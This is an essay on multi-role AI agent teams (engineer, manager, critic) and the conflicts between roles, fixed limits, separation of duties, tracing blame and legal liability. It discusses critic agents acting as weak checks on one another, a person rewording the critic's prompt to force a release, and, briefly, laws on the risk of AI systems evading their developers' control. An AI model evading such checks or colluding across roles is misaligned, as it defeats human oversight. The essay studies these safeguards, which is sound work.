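If each role has its own goals, one agent in opposed roles seems to have opposed duties. If good engineers never release software with an unexplained fault, and good managers keep their promises to customers, an agent playing both roles will fail in one duty when software promised for Friday has such a fault. Human institutions often avoid this conflict by assigning the roles to different people. For example, a lawyer may not represent both sides of a lawsuit.

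One reply is that most professional duties concern conduct, not outcomes. The engineer's duty could be to investigate the lost bookings, report them accurately and recommend against release until someone has found the cause. The manager's duty could be to tell the team about the contract and warn the customer early about any delay. One agent could do all of this whether or not the release goes ahead. The reply works less well if the engineer has a duty to block the release, as a safety inspector might. A developer should then give one role the power to block the release and make clear that the manager has no duty to overcome the block.

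*RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how models settle conflicts between roles when nobody gives them a rule. It contains 13,914 short stories in which a person has to choose between two roles from a set of 65, such as a researcher with a deadline and a parent with a sick child. Each role's situation has one of three levels of urgency, and in a sample of 300 stories, people agreed with the urgency labels 98 percent of the time. Ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to say which role the person should put first.

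Shin and colleagues scored the models with

S = 100 × average of [(p₊ − 1)² + (p₌ − 0.5)² + (p₋ − 0)²],

where p₊, p₌ and p₋ are how often the model chooses a role when its situation is more urgent than, as urgent as, or less urgent than the other. A model that always follows urgency, and is evenly divided when urgency is equal, scores 0. Choosing at random gives 25 + 0 + 25, or 50. A model with a fixed ranking of roles that ignores urgency scores 125. The ten models scored between 72 and 86, and Shin and colleagues conclude that they follow urgency less well than chance.

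That conclusion is too strong, because the score also penalizes consistent preferences. Suppose that in half the pairs of roles, a model chooses the more urgent one, and picks a favorite when urgency is equal. In the other half, it follows a fixed ranking. It would score 25 on the first half and 125 on the second, averaging 75. Yet it would choose the more urgent role in three quarters of the cases where urgency differs, compared with half for random choice. The results are still good evidence of strong fixed preferences. For example, GPT-4.1 heavily favored occupations over family, friendship and religion.

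The models in this test advised a person and did not play either role. Every pair combined roles from different areas of life, so an engineer never faced a manager. For the Friday team, a developer could vary the urgency between two versions of the conflict. One version could have 20 lost bookings and a relaxed customer, and the other could have one lost booking and a customer about to leave. If the same role wins both times, the model probably favors that role regardless of urgency.

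### Limits that no role may break

Limits reduce the damage that a favorite role or a gamed score can do. If the Friday team excludes any option with a reliability score below 5, the full release is excluded regardless of the weights or the manager's speed scores. But the limit gives more power to whoever sets the reliability scores. An engineer who lowers the small release's score from 7 to 4 leaves postponing as the only option.

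AI companies already want some rules and values to stay fixed whatever role a model plays. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks fixed "root" rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. A developer can tell the model to act as an engineer, but role-play must not change how the model interprets higher-level rules. The model also may not adopt goals of its own, such as gaining resources or enforcing morality.

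Similarly, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic wants Claude to take on personas as a good actor takes on parts, while its own values stay the same. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes one limit on these personas, which is that Claude must "never deny being an AI" to someone who sincerely asks, even while playing another AI persona.

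This treats the actor view of a model as an aim. It suits a design with limits that apply to every role, because the engineer and the manager should both refuse to lie to the customer. It may also make the roles less distinct, as Claudius and Seymour Cash both being lenient suggests.

Under OpenAI's order of authority, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level. If the roles share one conversation and the program adds the manager's prompt after the engineer's, "meet the deadline" may cancel "never release with an unexplained fault". The developer could make the engineer's rule binding by putting it in a developer message and the role prompts in user messages, which rank lower. Quoted text and tool results have no authority, so if the program labels the manager's messages as one of these, the engineer can use the information in them without having to follow them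 as orders.

Limits can also conflict. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction. This is sensible for preventing catastrophes but less helpful on Friday, when doing nothing breaks the contract. If the company adopted both "no unexplained faults" and "no missed contract dates" as limits, every option would break one of them. "Never hide a known fault from the customer" is a better limit because the team can follow it whether it releases or waits.

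Written limits don't guarantee compliance either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the *Model Spec* in 87 percent of its tests, up from 72 percent for GPT-4o. In a team, a limit also has to reach every role. OpenAI requires an agent that delegates work to hold its sub-agents to the same agreed scope and to any later order to stop. Shen and colleagues found that teams tended to drop limits that nobody had written into the smaller tasks.

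Srinivasan and colleagues tested several ways to maintain attention to safety. Reviews by other coders did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. The table shows the average gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, for the more successful changes.

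| Change to the team | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Document stating the safety requirements | 15.2 |
| One coder as safety lead, able to change any file | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 |

The gain from group chat was not statistically significant, and the safety lead's effect was uneven across models. The combination was the most reliable, bringing teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis task and, for most models, on the news task, although Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind there. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own modules without making them test the whole program more often, as the lead did.

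So the most successful team had goals at both levels. Everyone shared the overall task, a document stated the safety requirements, and one role had the duty and the power to enforce them. For the Friday release, the engineer could have that role, with instructions to test the complete booking process and the power to stop the release. The manager and the critic could keep their own aims, and the company would decide how to weigh speed against reliability in cases that the limits leave open.

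This arrangement favors caution, and the experiments don't show how much caution is right. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as the target, and in their tasks every gain in safety meant losing money or readers. A company that considers the single agent too cautious would need a different target. It might reasonably give the engineer less power over a photo-sharing app than over a program that decides who receives treatment.

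## Who is responsible for what a role did?

If a company gives one role the power to stop a release, people will look to that role when a release goes wrong. Suppose the critic in the Friday team has this power and approves the plan, and the new version goes out to every user. On Saturday the load rises, the software loses several hundred bookings, and the customer asks who allowed this. The log shows that the critic approved the release, but the same model also argued for the date as the manager and assessed the code as the engineer.

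Blaming the critic could mean that its approval helped cause the loss, which is true if the program would otherwise have held the release. It could also mean that the critic did its job badly, for instance by approving a plan with no test of old accounts. A developer can act on that by rewriting the prompt. But the customer probably means that someone owes them an explanation and compensation. The critic is a poor candidate for that because it has no money and no job to lose, and the instance that wrote "approved" may have ended on Friday. If the company punished the model by withdrawing it, it would also lose the engineer role that had warned about the lost bookings, since the same model plays both.

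### Why nobody should approve their own work

Companies try to prevent such failures through *separation of duties*. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* describes the aim as ensuring that no one person can start, approve, carry out and conceal a transaction. For example, a clerk who enters a supplier's invoice can't also approve the payment. An independent auditor from outside the company, who doesn't answer to its managers, later checks and reports on their work.

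With people, these controls can take a good deal for granted that no longer holds when one model fills every post.

| What the control relies on | Two people | Two roles on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can finish the job alone | Separate logins | Holds if each role has its own permissions |
| Each knows things the other doesn't | Different documents and colleagues | Holds if the roles have separate contexts |
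| They make different mistakes | Different training and experience | Mostly fails, because errors in the weights are common to both |
| Each has something to lose | A job, a license, a reputation | Fails |

So the controls on access lose the least when one agent plays every role. A program can refuse to release anything without the critic's approval, and it won't make an exception for a friend. The roles also can't take bribes. But a human reviewer's signature reassures people partly because the reviewer, unlike a role, has to live with the consequences of approving a bad release.

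A team of roles can also hide a lack of separation of duties among the people who run it. Suppose the employee who promised the Friday date also maintains the prompts, and on Thursday changes the critic's instructions from "approve only if every test has passed" to "approve unless you find a serious fault". The manager, the engineer and the critic all follow their instructions, and the log shows three separate judgments, but one person has decided the outcome.

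COSO, the US committee behind a widely used framework for companies' internal controls, addresses this case in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). It recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs, and treating prompts as controlled settings, with a version history and documented approval of changes. This seems the most useful adaptation of the old rule, because it divides duties among people again, who do have different interests.

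### Guidance on agents that check agents

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a chain of agents can combine traditionally separate roles in one process, and that a single flaw in a shared model can affect all of them. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, though models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cybersecurity agencies, recommends matching the approval an action needs to its stakes. Several agents should approve a moderate-stakes action, and a human should also approve a high-stakes one. The system's designers or operators, not the AI, should decide which actions need a human. The moderate category is the weak point because three approvals may be worth little more than one if the approving agents are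 role prompts on one model.

March 2026 guidance from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, says that when auditors use AI, either humans or other language models may carry out reviews, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) says a "human in the loop" need not inspect every step and can instead review an agent's work at specific points. But the FRC says the audit firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for the audit's quality, so a model can do a reviewer's work without taking on the reviewer's responsibility.

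Accounting products that depend on this arrangement are already on sale. *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (Fulmore, 2026) describes agents that reconcile accounts, draft journal entries and hand a finished package to a person to sign. How much the signature adds depends on what the person did before signing. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves an entry using only the AI's output from one who redoes all or a sample of the work. Similarly, someone who signs the release after reading only "approved by the critic" has not checked the work, as they would have by rerunning the load test.

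Even a careful person may stop checking after a hundred correct approvals. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, calls this automation bias and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. A company could test its approvers by occasionally giving them a plan with a deliberate fault.

In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a US government project, listed separate proposed security guidelines for single-agent and multi-agent systems. If these are adopted, a company that runs three roles on one model would need to know which set applies to it.

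### Tracing an error through three roles

After the failure on Saturday, the company will want to know where the mistake began. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a way to trace mistakes through a team of three agents. A planner proposes an answer to a question, an executor works on the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result and can change it. Barrak built eight of these teams from GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They answered 673 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks AGIEval (school and university exams), PythonIO (programming) and LogiQA (logic).

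In the simple version, each role just passed its answer on. In the "accountable" version, roles handed over their work in a consistent format, and a program recorded each role's answer. The table gives accuracy (%) for four of the eight teams, first in the simple version and then in the accountable one.

| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in every role | 57.4 → 77.2 | 73.2 → 89.0 | 71.5 → 71.4 |
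| Claude in every role | 89.0 → 89.7 | 61.4 → 97.6 | 79.6 → 79.5 |
| Gemini in every role | 91.6 → 93.5 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 85.2 |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87.1 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 83.8 |

Across all eight teams and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The structured handoff, which Barrak credits for the gain, can't explain all of it, because the planner goes first and receives no handoff. As a planner, Claude was right on 96 percent of the PythonIO questions, compared with 54 percent when it answered them alone. Much of the improvement probably came from a clearer prompt or answer format. The accountable version also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer.

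The results do show why it helps to save every role's answer. In the simple PythonIO runs, the score depended almost entirely on which model was the critic, the last role. It was 99 percent with Gemini, 72 to 73 percent with GPT-4o and 61 to 64 percent with Claude. One team that used Gemini as planner and executor and GPT-4o as critic scored 71.7 percent. Since Gemini alone scored 99.2 percent, the critic had probably replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. Someone who saw only the final answers might have blamed the planner for the errors.

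To assign blame for a wrong final answer, Barrak's program applies these rules in order:

1. If the executor was right and the critic was wrong, the error began with the critic.
2. If the planner was right and the executor was wrong, it began with the executor.
3. Otherwise, it began with the planner.

Suppose the right decision was to postpone, but the planner writes "release", the executor agrees and the critic approves. Under the third rule, the planner is at fault. The critic can be at fault under that rule only for changing a right answer to a wrong one, never for approving a wrong one, even though the critic's job is to catch other roles' errors. If fault instead went to the last role able to stop the error, the same log would put the critic at fault. The log isn't enough to decide which rule to use, because that depends on what each role was supposed to do.

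Barrak concludes that most unrepaired failures began with the planner. The third rule makes this conclusion more likely, since it assigns the failure to the planner whenever all three roles are wrong. Later roles also corrected many of the planner's mistakes. GPT-4o was wrong as a planner in 213 of 526 AGIEval cases, but its two teams gave only about 84 wrong final answers, so the executors and critics must have corrected at least 129 of those mistakes.

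These rules also need a standard for judging whether a decision was reasonable. The company learns on Saturday that the software it released on Friday failed, but this doesn't prove that approving it on Friday was unreasonable. If the test logs had shown no failures in 500 runs, a good critic might have approved it too.

Real records may be less tidy than Barrak's. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case where several agents approve payments or update records, something goes wrong, and fragmented logs make it hard to find the cause. It recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, keeping one log of all exchanges and preventing agents from changing the logs. Even with these measures, a message labeled "critic" may come from a model that has lost the critic's instructions, as happened with Paul.

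With good records, the company can usually find the faulty step and fix it, but that doesn't make the step accountable. An investigator can trace a crash to a cracked bolt, but the airline or the manufacturer has to explain why the bolt was still in use.

### Many hands, or one pair

The difficulty is older than AI. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson held that officials are responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. He rejected both automatically blaming the person at the top and blaming only the organization, which lets everyone in it escape responsibility.

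If the Friday team is several agents, we can ask these questions about each role separately. The manager never saw the logs, so it has an excuse unless it should have asked for them. The critic had the power to stop the release and used it badly. If the team is one agent, the manager no longer has that excuse, because the agent that argued for the Friday release also knew about the lost bookings. A company that wants an excuse therefore has a reason to describe its system as several agents.

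Either way, many people still had a hand in what happened. One company trained the model. Another employs the person who wrote the prompts, the person who decided that the manager wouldn't see the logs, and the executive who promised the date. Thompson's questions suit these people better, because they can understand blame and respond to it. The person who kept the logs from the manager can hardly use the manager's ignorance as an excuse.

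In *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, Peter French (1979) argued that companies can be morally responsible in their own right. He held that a company has an *internal decision structure*, consisting of a chart of who has authority over what and rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's own. When employees act through this structure, he argued, the company acts for its own reasons, which may not be any employee's reasons.

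The Friday team has both parts of such a structure, since a program sets out which role reports to which and whose approval releases the software. If the roles are separate agents, the structure combines their acts into a decision by the company. If they are one agent, the roles are steps in its reasoning, and the company's structure applies only when the agent's approval leads to a release. In both cases the company released the software, so we can apply French's theory without first settling the number of agents. But if we blame only the company, individuals could escape responsibility in the way that worried Thompson.

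### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody to blame for what a machine does if it learns as it operates. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict a learning machine's behavior, it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must then give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

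The model in the Friday team has fixed weights, but its behavior depends on contexts nobody could fully foresee. If the roles are separate agents, the gap may widen, because the outcome also depends on how they influence one another. If they are one agent, there is at least a single system to test, though its developers still can't predict every answer.

However, people can foresee a kind of mistake even when they can't predict a particular instance of it. Nobody could have known that the critic would write "approved" at four o'clock on Friday, but anyone who had tried a few language models would have known that it might approve a bad plan. The company chose to let that approval release the software without a further check, and it had full control over that choice. So the gap in this case seems small.

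*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (Christian List, 2021) compares AI systems with companies, since both can be agents without being human. List considers an agent fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and controls which one it takes. He thinks that AI systems could meet these conditions in principle, and that until they do, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone has agreed to accept liability.

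The number of agents matters more here. A critic that sees only the release plan can't assess the risk of lost bookings, so it fails the second condition. The whole team, which has the logs, the contract and the test plan, might meet it, just as a company can know more than any one of its employees. But the team would have to combine this knowledge and act on it, which a team of agents running the same model may not do. List's other option, having a person or company take on the liability, works with any number of agents.

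### Where the law puts the duties now

Current law is closer to that second option. It generally doesn't treat an AI system as a person who can owe duties, so it places those duties on the people and companies that make and use the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travelers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company that blamed its agent's "critic" role would probably lose too.

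Developers also have duties. As Arbel and colleagues note, California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to assess and mitigate the risk that a system will evade its developer's or user's control. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for harm from a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. The directive covers lost data only if the data isn't used professionally, so a hotel that lost its booking records would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

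The EU's AI Act also places duties on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their work. For uses the act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Booking software wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Individual users have fewer special duties, but can still be liable under ordinary law if they use an agent carelessly or to commit fraud.

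None of these rules depends on the number of roles, so a company can't reduce its liability by splitting one agent into three or merging three into one. The design may still matter as evidence of whether the company took reasonable care. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, notes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. A court might therefore ask whether the critic's approval was a real check.

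Replacing human staff with roles removes one possible defendant. Arbel and colleagues explain that under US agency law, an employer can be liable for choosing or supervising an employee carelessly, and employees are also liable for their own wrongdoing. A customer harmed by a human reviewer's fraud could therefore sue both the company and the reviewer, but if the reviewer were an AI, the customer could not sue it.

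### Should the law count AI agents?

Arbel and colleagues want to fill that position. They distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identity links each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that did the harm. They argue that thin identity isn't enough, just as punishing only the employer wouldn't be enough when an employee commits murder. The employer often can't know what the employee is planning, but the employee can decide not to do it.

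They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the law must count agents correctly. Whichever twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty does, so the law must treat them as one agent and punish both. An engineer role and a critic role on one model could be like either pair, depending on their goals.

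Arbel and colleagues don't expect judges to work this out, so they propose a new kind of company, the *A-corp*, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and only actions with its digital certificate would count as its own. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other agents limited permissions. A manager that shared control carelessly could lose the money and computing power it needs for its goals, so managers would share control only with agents that had the same goals. They expect badly run A-corps to go out of business and the survivors to act as coherent units that respond to fines.

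In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its congress a bill that would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

Fines probably would not influence a role such as the critic. Arbel and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that AI agents already adjust their plans when costs change, whether or not they are conscious. This is plausible for a long-running agent with a budget, but less so for a critic that starts afresh with each plan and has no stake in next month's accounts. A developer could change that critic's behavior more easily by editing its prompt than by fining it.

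The proposal also conflicts with the purpose of having different roles. If managers give important permissions only to agents that share their goals, a critic with a different aim is unlikely to get the power to stop a release. Lower-ranking agents in an A-corp may have other goals, but they have less influence. The pressure that makes an A-corp easy to identify could therefore remove the disagreement that an organization wants from its critic.

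Other scholars object to giving such entities any legal standing. Lynn LoPucki has called for banning businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp would have human owners, which partly answers the objection, but an owner may know nothing about a particular decision.

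The humans behind the Friday release are easy to identify because one company runs all three roles, but the customer needs a specific person to be responsible. COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. The critic's owner would be someone who can read the logs, rerun the test and refuse the release. If the company gives that person 200 approvals a day and no time to review them, it will have someone to blame, but the next release will be no safer.
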